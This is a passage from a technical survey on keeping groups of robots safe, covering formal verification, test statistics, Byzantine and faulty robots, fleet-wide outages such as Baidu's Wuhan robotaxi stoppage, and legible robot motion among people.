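*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a check that covers two robots together, a four-legged Go2 and a small car-like SVEA. A program calculates the region each robot could reach if it carried out its next command, then compares these regions with the obstacles and with each other. If the robots would come too close, the program overrides the language model and makes them hold their positions while it re-evaluates. This prevents the collision, but as at the doorway, something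 still has to decide which robot goes first.

In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), robots that each have part of the relevant information pool it to decide together whether an action is safe, and gather more if necessary. For example, a robot about to push a trolley through a door may be unable to detect a person behind the door, while a robot on the other side can. For groups of language-model agents in general, *QuadSentinel* (2025) turns written policies into checks on the whole group's messages and actions, so it can detect a violation that builds up over several steps.

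A joint check needs access to every robot's plans and the authority to stop any of them, which is realistic when they all have one owner. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address. They are writing about software agents, but the same applies to the taxis from three companies that blocked one another in Austin, because each company could have checked only its own car's actions.

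## Proving and testing joint behaviour before deployment

A run-time check acts only when the robots are already working, perhaps among people. Developers can look for failures earlier by analysing a mathematical model of the group, simulating the group or testing the real robots. A proof covers everything that can happen in the model, including cases that never occur in a test, but tests on real robots can reveal effects that the model leaves out.

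### Searching every possible run

Model checking is an automatic search through everything a system can do. The user describes the system as a set of states with transitions between them and writes the requirement as a formula in temporal logic. A program then either confirms that every possible run satisfies the formula or produces a run that violates it.

For robots A and B at the doorway, suppose each can be before the door, in it or through it, which gives nine joint states. The safety formula

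G ¬(in_A ∧ in_B)

means that A and B are never in the doorway at the same step. The liveness formula

F through_A ∧ F through_B

means that A gets through sooner or later, and so does B. (G stands for "at every step" and F for "at some step, now or later".) The program starts with both robots before the door and follows every transition that their rules allow. If both robots move at the same time, three possible rules give these results.

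| Rule | Joint states reached | Safety formula | Liveness formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each yields while the other is near | 1 | Holds | Fails, because both wait forever |
| Each enters if the doorway is empty | 3 | Fails, because both enter at once | Holds, but only because the model lets robots drive through each other |
| A enters at once, B waits until A is through | 5 | Holds | Holds |

If the model is finite, a model checker can refute a liveness claim, which someone watching real robots cannot do. A run that never ends must eventually return to an earlier state. If the checker finds a loop in which robot A never gets through, that loop is a complete counterexample.

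The result also depends on which transitions the model includes. If A can stall indefinitely, the last rule in the table no longer guarantees liveness, because B could wait forever. Engineers often assume that every stall ends eventually, but then their proof doesn't apply if A breaks down.

### A swarm that gathers food

Konur, Dixon and Fisher's *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* applies model checking to a swarm of robots that look for food and take it back to a nest. At any time, each robot is searching, grabbing food, bringing it home, returning without any, or resting. Searching uses the swarm's energy, and food adds to it. Because finding food depends partly on chance, the paper uses PRISM, a model checker that calculates the probability that a formula holds.

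The model checker PRISM could handle models with about 10¹⁰ states. Even if timers are ignored, 100 robots with five states each have 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, joint states. Because the robots are identical, the model tracked only how many were in each state. This leaves about 4.6 million combinations for 100 robots and 2.7 billion for 500, though the full model also tracked time and energy.

The team checked several properties, with these results:

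- With 100 to 500 robots and a fixed chance of finding food, the probability that the swarm's energy stays at or above its starting level after the first 2,000 seconds is 0.59.
- When food becomes scarcer over time, the swarm never loses more than 5% of its starting energy.
- When resting robots go out again more readily if others are bringing food home, the probability that at least ten robots are searching at all times after 2,000 seconds is 0.99. This check covered 100 to 200 robots.

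The figure of 0.59 probably reflects the share of settings in which the swarm does well, not the chance that a particular swarm will do well. It covers every probability of finding food from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. In the team's simulations, the swarm gained energy when that probability was above 0.5 and lost energy when it was below. The counting model also replaces individual luck with average numbers, rounded to whole robots, so the settings largely determine the outcome.

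Averages can also hide random drift, as in the swarm that had to choose between two sites. Konur and colleagues left collision avoidance out of their model too, so their results cover whether the swarm can feed itself, not whether its robots would collide.

### Proofs for every group size

Counting makes large groups manageable, but each check covers only the group sizes that someone chose. Parameterised verification aims to prove a property for any number of robots, which is useful when nobody knows the number in advance. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the example of a robot cannon defending a position against a swarm of unknown size.

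Kouvaros and Lomuscio use a cutoff in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013). A cutoff is a group size for which the result of a check also holds for all larger groups. In their example, each robot moves along its own track with a faulty position sensor and has to stop in a goal region. The property to check is that whenever a robot has stopped, the information it has guarantees that every other robot is in the goal region. The table gives their results from checking whole groups directly.

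| Robots | Joint states | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | under 0.1 seconds |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 18 seconds |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10⁵⁷ | 868 seconds |
| 90 | unknown | no result within an hour |

The program could check systems of up to 60 robots because it stores sets of states in compressed form instead of listing them. Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove a cutoff that makes such large checks unnecessary. Because the property concerns two robots at a time, checking a system of two is enough for any larger number.

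The proof shows that any two robots can behave in the same ways on their own as in a larger group, apart from pauses while other robots move. They could do anything on their own that they do in the larger group. Adding robots doesn't rule out any of the pair's behaviour either, because the additional robots can copy one of the two. In general, the cutoff is the number of different robots that the formula refers to.

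This works only for identical robots with a finite number of states, where each action involves either one robot alone or all of them together. The formula also must not refer to "the next step", because such formulas can be used to count the robots.

These conditions are restrictive. If one robot can be in a doorway, a robot that copies it can be there too, so no group of this kind can satisfy the doorway's safety formula. The robots in the example avoid this problem because each has its own track. Other methods cover robots that interact in pairs. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) explains that when robots are indistinguishable, the number in each state describes the whole group, which makes many such problems solvable.

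No algorithm can determine for every group of robots whether the group will ever reach a bad state, because the general problem is undecidable. A long enough row of very simple robots can act as a computer's memory, with each robot storing one symbol. A method that could always determine whether such a group ever reaches a bad state could therefore also determine whether any computer program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

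In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019) find that the problem is also undecidable for swarms whose robots act partly at random. They offer a procedure that does not always give an answer but is correct when it does, and they test it on a food-gathering swarm.

### Proving each robot correct on the assumption that others keep their promises

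Assume-guarantee reasoning checks robots one at a time instead of in a joint model, so no check has to cover every combination of their states. Suppose we check robot B alone and show that it stays out of a doorway until robot A is through, whatever A does. We can then assume this when checking A alone, and show that A gets through safely.

Joint behaviour is harder to prove when each robot's guarantee depends on the other's, but such circular reasoning is sometimes sound. Suppose each robot is guaranteed to stay below 1 m/s at the next step as long as the other has done so up to now. If both start below 1 m/s, both will stay below it at the next step, and therefore at every later step.

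The argument fails if the promises refer to the same step. Suppose A promises to stay out of the doorway whenever B stays out, and B promises the same about A. If both enter at once, neither has broken its promise, and they collide. Circular promises about liveness also fail, because the reasoning has no first step to start from. If A promises to go through eventually provided that B does, and B promises the same about A, both can wait forever without breaking their promises.

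Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give a numerical test for when robots can rely on one another. Let V₁ and V₂ measure how far two robots are from their goals, and suppose that

dV₁/dt ≤ −*a*V₁ + *b*V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ −*a*V₂ + *b*V₁.

Each robot corrects its own error at rate *a* and picks up some of the other's at rate *b*. Adding the two inequalities gives

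d(V₁ + V₂)/dt ≤ −(*a* − *b*)(V₁ + V₂).

If *a* is larger than *b*, the total error shrinks towards zero and both robots reach their goals, but the proof fails if *b* is larger. For bigger groups, the coefficients form a matrix whose off-diagonal entries must not be negative and whose eigenvalues must all have negative real parts.

The condition on the off-diagonal entries is enough for safety. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the robots' barrier functions and *h*₁ falls to zero while *h*₂ is still non-negative, the condition makes d*h*₁/d*t* at least *b* times *h*₂, so *h*₁ cannot become negative. As with the promises about speed, mutual reliance is easier to justify for safety than for liveness.

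### Verifying learned controllers

A neural network has no readable rules to turn into a model, and checking even one network is NP-hard. Many learned controllers for large groups therefore come with experiments instead of a completed proof. One example is the graph-based barrier functions that steered 1,024 simulated robots. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out that any function meeting the method's conditions would guarantee safety for any number of robots, but nobody verified that the trained network meets those conditions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) names groups of learning agents as one of two settings where the limits of current verification are clearest.

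Direct checks cover very small groups. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) analysed teams of two and four simulated agents whose neural networks have memory. For each team, they checked whether the first agent reaches one of several landmarks and stays there, looking at most nine time steps ahead. The computing time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. They also proved that without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable in general, even for a single agent.

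Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, checked teams of five to seven simulated drones that moved on a 20 by 20 grid and sent one another messages. They replaced each drone's neural network with a simpler imitation that the model checker PRISM can analyse. The imitation is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. To avoid modelling all the drones together, they calculated the probability of a collision for each pair and added these up. The probability of at least one collision in the team cannot be higher than that sum.

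For seven drones, the sum was 0.41%, below the team's limit of 1% and close to the 0.38% they measured in simulations of the original networks. Sixteen of their 18 requirements held, including all five on safety. But this is not a proof about the networks:

- The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. Seven drones make 1,400 decisions in 200 steps, so about 29 would differ.
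- The model of how the other drones behave comes from 1,000 simulated runs. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that errors in it could add up to 1.68 percentage points for seven drones. They write that the total would still be below the limit, but 0.41 + 1.68 is about 2.1%.
- The number of pairs grows quickly. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and at 0.03% each, the sum is 1.35%, which exceeds the limit even if every pair is safe enough by itself.

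Zhou and colleagues train networks together with their proofs. A verification program searches for states that break the proof's conditions, the team adds these states to the training data, and the cycle repeats until the program finds none. For a platoon, a line of cars that follow one another under automatic control, this took 37 minutes with three cars and two hours with six. With 30 and 300 cars, it did not finish within the time limit.

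They therefore reuse the three-car proof for longer platoons, where each car has the same dynamics and the same arrangement of neighbours. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) uses a similar shortcut to verify string stability. Verifying a mixed platoon of 50 vehicles this way took 1,108 seconds on average, while checking everything from scratch timed out.

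However, the theorem by Zhou and colleagues, as worded, cannot be applied to a platoon longer than the verified one, because it requires every car in the new platoon to have its own counterpart in the verified one. The safety conditions may still carry over, because each concerns only a car and its neighbours, but the eigenvalue condition for reaching the goal depends on the whole matrix. Suppose each car corrects its own error at a rate of 1 and picks up the error of each direct neighbour at a rate of 0.6. The eigenvalue condition then holds for a line of three or four cars but fails for five or more, because cars in the middle have two neighbours and longer lines have more such cars.

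A group of robots can have a high chance of failure even when there is a correct proof for each robot. *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2025) constructs controllers for 20 simulated agents and calculates a guaranteed minimum probability that all of them stay within bounds. According to the paper, this probability should fall as the group grows. If each agent independently has a 99% chance of staying within bounds, the chance that all 20 do so is only 82%.

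### What tests can show

A simulator can put robots into dangerous encounters thousands of times without hurting anyone, and repeat them after the software is changed. A collision in a realistic simulation is useful evidence of a software fault, but the absence of collisions is weaker evidence that the software is safe because, as Konur and colleagues note, simulations and tests examine only a small number of a swarm's possible behaviours.

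Driving on real roads includes situations that nobody thought to simulate, but most miles are uneventful and serious failures are rare. A simple calculation shows how much a record without failures can prove. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of no failure in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

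*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

According to the rule of three, if the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure would be less than 5%. The table applies the rule to results from earlier sections, treating the trials as independent.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
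|---|---|
| 250 simulated runs of the method that makes indecision unstable | 1.2% of runs |
| 30,000 tasks in a warehouse with 100 robots | 1 in 10,000 tasks |

The warehouse completed about 10,000 tasks a day for three days without a collision, but that record is compatible with an average of one collision a day.

Rare events require far more evidence. To show that a fleet causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, its operator would need 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 470 million miles, because the bound after a single failure is about 4.7/*n*. Even if a type of failure had not happened on any of Waymo's 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, it could still happen on two rides in a million, which is once every ten days at 51,000 rides a day.

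Miles driven are also the wrong way to measure how well a fleet has been tested for many group failures. A standoff between driverless taxis requires at least two in the same place, so a small fleet can drive a long way without testing for one. If a fleet grows from 4,000 to 20,000 cars in the same area, the number of possible pairs grows about 25-fold and the number of possible groups of three about 125-fold. The small fleet's record therefore contains few of the encounters that will be common in the large one.

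### Why a fleet's miles are not independent trials

The rule of three assumes that one trial's outcome does not affect the chances of another. Cars in the same fleet run the same software and often drive in the same weather, on the same streets and with the same map. If one misjudges a situation, the others are likely to misjudge it too.

Suppose 1,000 cars drive for 30 days without a failure. Treating each car's day as a separate trial gives 30,000 trials and an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the daily failure rate. But suppose the software has a fault that stops every car in the city whenever there is dense fog. On any given day, either all the cars fail or none do, so for this fault there are only 30 trials. The upper bound is about 10% of days, and adding another 1,000 cars in the same city would not reduce it. Driving in more cities and seasons would help more, because it would test the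 fleet in new conditions.

Software updates weaken the evidence further. Qin and colleagues warn that a system that performs well with one version can fail silently after an upgrade, and that the members of a fleet may run different versions. Miles driven with the old software count as evidence about the new version only if the update did not change the behaviour in question. While an update spreads through a fleet, cars with the old version meet cars with the new one, and neither version's earlier record includes such encounters.

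## Faulty members, dishonest members and faults shared by a whole fleet

A large group of robots is not necessarily reliable, even though a group of ten that loses one still has nine. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* points out that this redundancy protects a swarm only against failures that do not influence the other robots' behaviour. Many failures do influence it, because robots in a group usually react to one another.

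### A broken robot that still sends signals

*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) examines a swarm whose robots stay together by radio. Each robot regularly broadcasts "I am here" and turns back when it loses contact with too many neighbours. The paper lists six faults a robot could have and works out how each would affect five things the swarm does, such as moving towards a beacon and surrounding it. Of the 30 combinations, 15 have no effect on the swarm, nine have a minor effect and six have a serious effect.

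In all six serious cases, a robot stands still while its radio keeps working. The others count it as a member and keep turning back towards it, so it anchors the swarm. A robot with no power at all does the least harm, because the others drive round it.

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured this effect with ten e-pucks, small laboratory robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. A single e-puck could detect whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, which pushed the whole group towards the beacon. Moving this way took at least five working robots. The table shows the average time the swarm took to leave failed robots behind, over ten runs for each kind of failure.

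| Failure | Average time |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s |
| One robot with only its motors broken | 879 s |
| Two robots with only their motors broken | 1,279 s, in the six runs that succeeded |

In the other four runs in which two robots had broken motors, the swarm failed completely. Even in the successful runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones. These repeated trials give a less favourable picture than a blog post by Winfield (2008), who took the swarm's escape in a film clip of such an experiment as a sign of very high fault tolerance.

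A failed robot becomes a hazard when the others have no room to pass it. In *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments*, Aina, Bagheri and Goldman (2025) propose that robots in tight spaces use physical contact with one another to cope with a failed member.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Suppose a single robot with broken motors is enough to stop a swarm, while dead robots matter only if all of them are dead. If p_m is the probability that a robot's motors fail and p_d the probability that it dies, Winfield and Nembrini give the reliability of *N* robots as

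*R* = (1 − p_m)ᴺ − (p_d)ᴺ.

Each additional robot makes it less likely that all are dead but more likely that one of them is an anchor, holding the others back. If each robot has a 0.1 chance of being dead (p_d) and a 0.001 chance of being an anchor (p_m), the swarm is most reliable with three or four robots, which is fewer than it needs to work.

Since real swarms can often break free, Bjerknes and Winfield compare how quickly robots fail with how quickly the swarm escapes the failed ones. A larger swarm is wider and moves more slowly, so its escape time is proportional to its size, at about 88 seconds per robot. They assume that each robot fails once in eight hours on average and that the swarm can cope with up to 10% of its robots failed.

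| Robots | Time to break free | Expected failures in that time | Failures the swarm can cope with | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 147 minutes | 26 | 10 | almost 0 |

The numbers are rough because the 10% limit comes from trials with ten robots, the eight hours come from a study of other robots, and the model treats every failure as the anchoring kind. The model also applies only to tasks that need several robots at once. If each robot searches its own part of a floor and one stalls, the group loses little more than that robot's work.

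More reliable robots help a good deal. If each robot failed once every 24 hours instead of every eight, a swarm of about 70 could be as reliable as one of 20 is now. Early repair may also help. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) finds that fixing gradual faults before they become failures works as well as or better than reacting afterwards in almost all the cases tested.

Bjerknes and Winfield want healthy robots to detect failed ones and isolate them, much as an immune system does, but detection is difficult. In one earlier method, all the robots flash their lights in sync, so the others can identify a dead robot because it doesn't flash. But Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020) point out in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* that a robot can keep flashing when it has a partial fault it hasn't detected or is under an attacker's control.

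### Robots that send false information

A robot may send wrong readings because it has dust on its sensor or because someone has hacked it. Strobel and colleagues call a robot Byzantine if its behaviour is unintended or inconsistent, whatever the cause. Such a robot may seem to work properly to some neighbours and not to others, and it can change its behaviour at any time. The name comes from a problem that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described in 1982, in which Byzantine generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

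Three robots cannot always reach agreement if one is Byzantine. Suppose B tells A that a corridor is free, while C reports that B called it blocked. Either B gave two different answers or C is misreporting, and A cannot tell which. With a fourth robot, D, the three that received B's message can compare what they heard and follow the majority. In general, a group that exchanges unsigned messages needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* Byzantine ones, so more than two-thirds must be honest.

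Digital signatures relax this limit because C can no longer invent a message from B. A blockchain uses these signatures in a shared record. Every robot keeps a copy, and the robots add to it in blocks under rules that make later changes easy to detect. The blockchain systems described here need an honest majority, so a group of 24 can tolerate up to 11 Byzantine robots, compared with seven when messages are unsigned.

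Robots can agree on a wrong answer. In the 2020 study, 20 simulated robots had to estimate how much of a floor was white. The true share was 75%, but up to seven Byzantine robots always reported 0%. When the robots averaged their neighbours' estimates, one Byzantine robot typically added more than ten percentage points to the honest robots' error. A method that discards the highest and lowest reports worked with up to about three Byzantine robots. The blockchain method discards reports far from the current average, and its error hardly changed even with seven.

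The blockchain method did less well when the swarm had to decide for itself when it had reached agreement. With seven Byzantine robots, the average error was then about 20 percentage points. The method's clearest advantage was against a Sybil attack, in which one robot invents many identities to gain more influence. A single attacker defeated both older methods. On the blockchain, every report required a deposit, so the attacker could not flood the swarm with messages.

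### Making false reports expensive

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested a similar scheme on real robots. A program stored on the blockchain applies these rules:

1. Every robot receives 20 free tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so free tokens become rarer over time.
2. A robot deposits 40 tokens to report an estimate.
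3. When there are as many reports as robots, the program rejects those too far from the swarm's current estimate and averages the rest.
4. Robots whose reports passed get their deposits back and share the deposits of the others.

If 16 robots report and the program rejects three, the other 13 gain about nine tokens each. Byzantine robots run out of tokens and can then report only rarely.

In the hardest test with real robots, nine of the 24 robots always reported 0% white on a floor that was 25% white. The median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, whereas a plain average would be about 9.4 points too low. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below three points.

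The blockchain's use of computing resources was mostly modest. It raised average processor use from about 5% to 31%, and memory use from 25% to about 40% after an hour. With 120 simulated robots, it took up 74 MB of storage after ten hours. Delay is a bigger problem, because blocks are at least 15 seconds apart and a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 15 metres in that time. Strobel and colleagues therefore suggest leaving time-critical decisions to each robot. The rules can also penalise honest robots. Two that sent poor estimates early on, before they had taken enough readings, earned far fewer tokens than the rest.

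Whether the program rejects the right reports depends on the first average, which it computes before it can reject anything. The 2023 paper gives the rejection limit as 20 percentage points, but *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gives it as ten, which fits the results better. With nine of 24 robots reporting 0%, the first average is about 15.6%, so a limit of 20 points would let the false reports through. With a limit of ten, honest reports of 25% pass by less than one point. With ten Byzantine robots, the first average would be 14.6%, and the program would reject honest reports of 25% even though 14 of the 24 robots were honest.

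Zakir and colleagues also show how a robot can get round the rule. If it always reports nine points below the current average, it stays within the limit and drags the estimate towards zero. They therefore let robots vote one another out, each using its own method of detection. A robot has to leave if at least half of the voters name it, and newcomers can vote only after a probation period.

In simulations that began with 12 honest robots, the team kept adding Byzantine ones until the last 15 minutes. The Byzantine share of the swarm peaked at 80% when probation lasted ten valid reports and at 100% when it lasted one. After the team stopped adding them, the share fell below a third with the longer probation but remained high with the shorter one. The votes also removed honest robots in all the experiments, partly because the detection method looks for suspiciously similar reports, and honest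 reports become more similar as the swarm approaches the right answer.

### When a whole fleet stops

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in traffic across Wuhan. Police said numerous cars had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. They attributed this to a "system failure" and were still investigating the cause, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A traffic police officer said in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet that at least 100 cars were affected. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), so the outage may have affected only part of the fleet.

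Police reported no injuries, though videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting stationary taxis from behind. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that one passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stuck on an elevated ring road and that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the passing traffic.

After about half an hour, an automated message in Lu's car gave the cause as a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a failure of the driving software. His explanation is plausible, but he was inferring it from outside the company, and "system failure" could equally describe a faulty server or a bad software update. Lu's car pulled off the main carriageway once the emergency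 call system responded, which suggests that it had been able to drive all along.

Such an outage is a common-cause fault, a single fault or condition that disables many agents at once. The condition can also come from outside the fleet. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks display at San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge, and crews had to tow several that had run out of battery (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The cars used up their charge in the same traffic jam, and each one that stalled probably made the jam worse for the rest. A power cut had stranded Waymo cars in the same city in December 2025.

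### Why spare units do not help

Suppose ten robots each fail once in a thousand hours, independently of one another, and a failure lasts an hour. The chance that all ten are out of action in a given hour is

0.001¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰,

which means practically never. Now suppose instead that the robots themselves never fail but all depend on one server, which fails once in a thousand hours. All ten then stop together about every six weeks.

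The average robot loses the same amount of working time in both cases, but with independent failures an operator almost always has at least eight working robots and can tow away any that break. With the shared server, either all ten robots work or none do.

In most real fleets, some failures are independent and others have a common cause. Even if the common-cause failures are only a small share of each robot's total, they determine how often the whole group stops.

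| Share of failures with a common cause | All ten fail together |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 10³⁰ hours |
| 1% | Once in 11 years |
| 10% | Once in 14 months |
| 100% | Once in six weeks |

An eleventh robot would not change the last three rows, but a second server would if it failed independently of the first. Both servers would then be down in the same hour only about once in 114 years. If both ran the same faulty program or relied on the same power supply, however, the second would add little.

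Robots that work without a central server can still share faults. Winfield and Nembrini argue that a swarm has no common point of failure because every robot decides for itself. Their argument applies to worn motors and flat batteries, but not to a bug in the software that the robots share. Feng and colleagues list several other things that connected vehicles share, including online maps, remote diagnostics and software updates.

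### Limiting the damage

The most direct remedy is to enable each robot to reach safety without outside help. For a driverless car, this means reaching a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state it should end up in when it cannot continue its trip. A car stopped in the middle lane of a ring road is stable but not safe. Zhu argues that cars in an outage should pull over to the roadside. To do that, a car needs a map, working sensors and enough charge, none of which should depend on a live connection.

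A fallback that works for one vehicle may not work for a hundred. If all the drones in a city lose contact at once and fly back to the same depot, they have to queue in the air while their batteries run down. Operators therefore need to test the fallback on a whole group. Feng and colleagues suggest causing faults deliberately and measuring how often the fallback succeeds and how long it takes. A better fallback would not have been enough for the Waymo cars in San Francisco, because a car with an empty battery cannot pull over. The operator would have had to keep more charge in reserve or send fewer cars to the fireworks.

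Staged updates limit how many vehicles a software fault can reach. Suppose an update makes each car stop once in 100 days on average. If 1,000 cars receive it at once, about ten will stop on the first day. If 20 cars try it for two weeks first, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them stops, and the other 980 are unaffected. Such a trial works poorly for faults with a rare trigger, such as dense fog. Operators can also divide the fleet among separate server systems, so that a fault in one of ten stops only a tenth of the cars.

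Isolation can keep a compromised robot from spreading false information. An operator that owns the whole fleet can cancel the robot's network access, and a swarm without an owner can vote to exclude it. The robot stays where it is, so the others still have to avoid it, and someone may have to fetch it. Automatic isolation can also become a common-cause fault. If a faulty update made every robot's readings look suspicious, the system might isolate the entire fleet.

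Varied software makes it less likely that one bug affects every robot, but the benefit is limited because different programs can still fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 separately written versions of one program did so far more often than if their failures had been independent. Varied software also conflicts with methods for avoiding collisions and deadlock that need every robot to run the same program. A reasonable compromise is to keep the driving software uniform and have a second team write the emergency stop, which is much smaller and has to work even when the driving software fails.

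## People who share space with robots and people who supervise them

An emergency stop protects people from a robot that has gone wrong. The rest of the time, people and robots that share a space have to predict each other's movements. Other people supervise fleets remotely and help when a robot signals for it. A method that works for one robot and one person can fail in either setting when there are many robots.

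### Motion that people can read

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what an observer expects once they know the robot's goal. Legible motion lets an observer work out the goal quickly and confidently from the first part of the movement. If a robot reaches straight for one of two cups that stand close together, its motion is predictable, but for much of the reach an observer can't tell which cup it is reaching for. If its hand curves outwards, away from the other cup, the motion is less predictable but more legible.

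To calculate legibility, they assume that observers expect efficient movement. Let V_G(*x*) be the cost of the cheapest path from point *x* to goal *G*. If all the goals seem equally likely at first, an observer who has watched the robot move from *s* to *q* gives goal *G* a probability proportional to

exp(V_G(*s*) − V_G(*q*)).

A goal therefore becomes more likely as the robot's remaining cost to reach it falls. The most legible path keeps the probability of the true goal high, especially early on.

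Suppose a robot is heading for one of two doors, both four metres ahead, one a metre to the left and the other a metre to the right, and the cost of travel is five units per metre. If the robot drives straight at the right-hand door, an observer gives that door a probability of 68% after the first metre. If it instead drives the first metre at 45 degrees to the right and then turns towards the door, the probability after that metre is 88%, and the trip is only about 4% longer.

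Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and scored points for fast, correct answers. They averaged 6.75 with the legible movements and 5.73 with the predictable ones. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. Other participants imagined the movement in advance and rated how well the video matched. The predictable movements matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, they got five different answers, so no single movement could have matched what all five expected.

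Exaggeration also has a limit. In a second experiment, a moderate curve made the dot's goal clearer, but a larger curve did not make it any clearer. Halfway through the most exaggerated movement, people were less confident about the goal and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor can usually guess that it is going to the other end, and mainly needs to know on which side it will pass. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a corridor two metres wide while a robot came the other way. Of the five controllers they compared, one signalled the robot's destination, three signalled its passing side and one signalled nothing.

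People changed speed most abruptly when the robot signalled its destination, and walked more smoothly with all three controllers that signalled a side. Two of these also adapted to the side the person seemed to prefer. Participants rated them about 5.7 out of 9 for competence, compared with 4.6 for the controller that signalled the robot's destination. In a second study with 45 participants, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

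The evidence is limited. Participants in the first study gave similar answers for all five controllers when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was heading, so the benefit showed in how they walked but not in their answers. They were also young, with an average age of 22, and the robot's normal speed was only 0.33 m/s.

Legible motion can take extra time. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), where a robot used its movements to show a person which goal it had inferred, the average task took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. Legibility is also harder with groups of people, because a swerve that is clear to one person may head straight towards another. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) notes that most work on legible decisions covers one agent and one human user. Its experiments found that teams collaborated more efficiently when their members could act legibly, but this does not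 show that robots can be legible to a crowd.

### Why robots freeze in crowds

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. When a crowd becomes complex enough, a robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

One cause is uncertainty about where people will be. Suppose a robot's prediction of a person's position can be wrong by up to half a metre for each second it looks ahead. Three seconds ahead, the person could be anywhere within 1.5 metres of the predicted position, a circle of about 7 m². In a crowd with one person for every 4 m², the combined area of these circles is nearly twice that of the floor, so the planner finds hardly any space that is certain to be free.

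Better predictions of each person don't solve this. If four people walk side by side towards the robot and fill a corridor, a perfect forecast of where they would walk without the robot still leaves no gap. In reality, they would probably move over, and the planner needs to account for that.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, therefore predict the paths of the robot and the people jointly. They start with the paths that each would be likely to take alone. They then multiply the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair at each moment,

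1 − *α* exp(−*d*/(2*h*²)),

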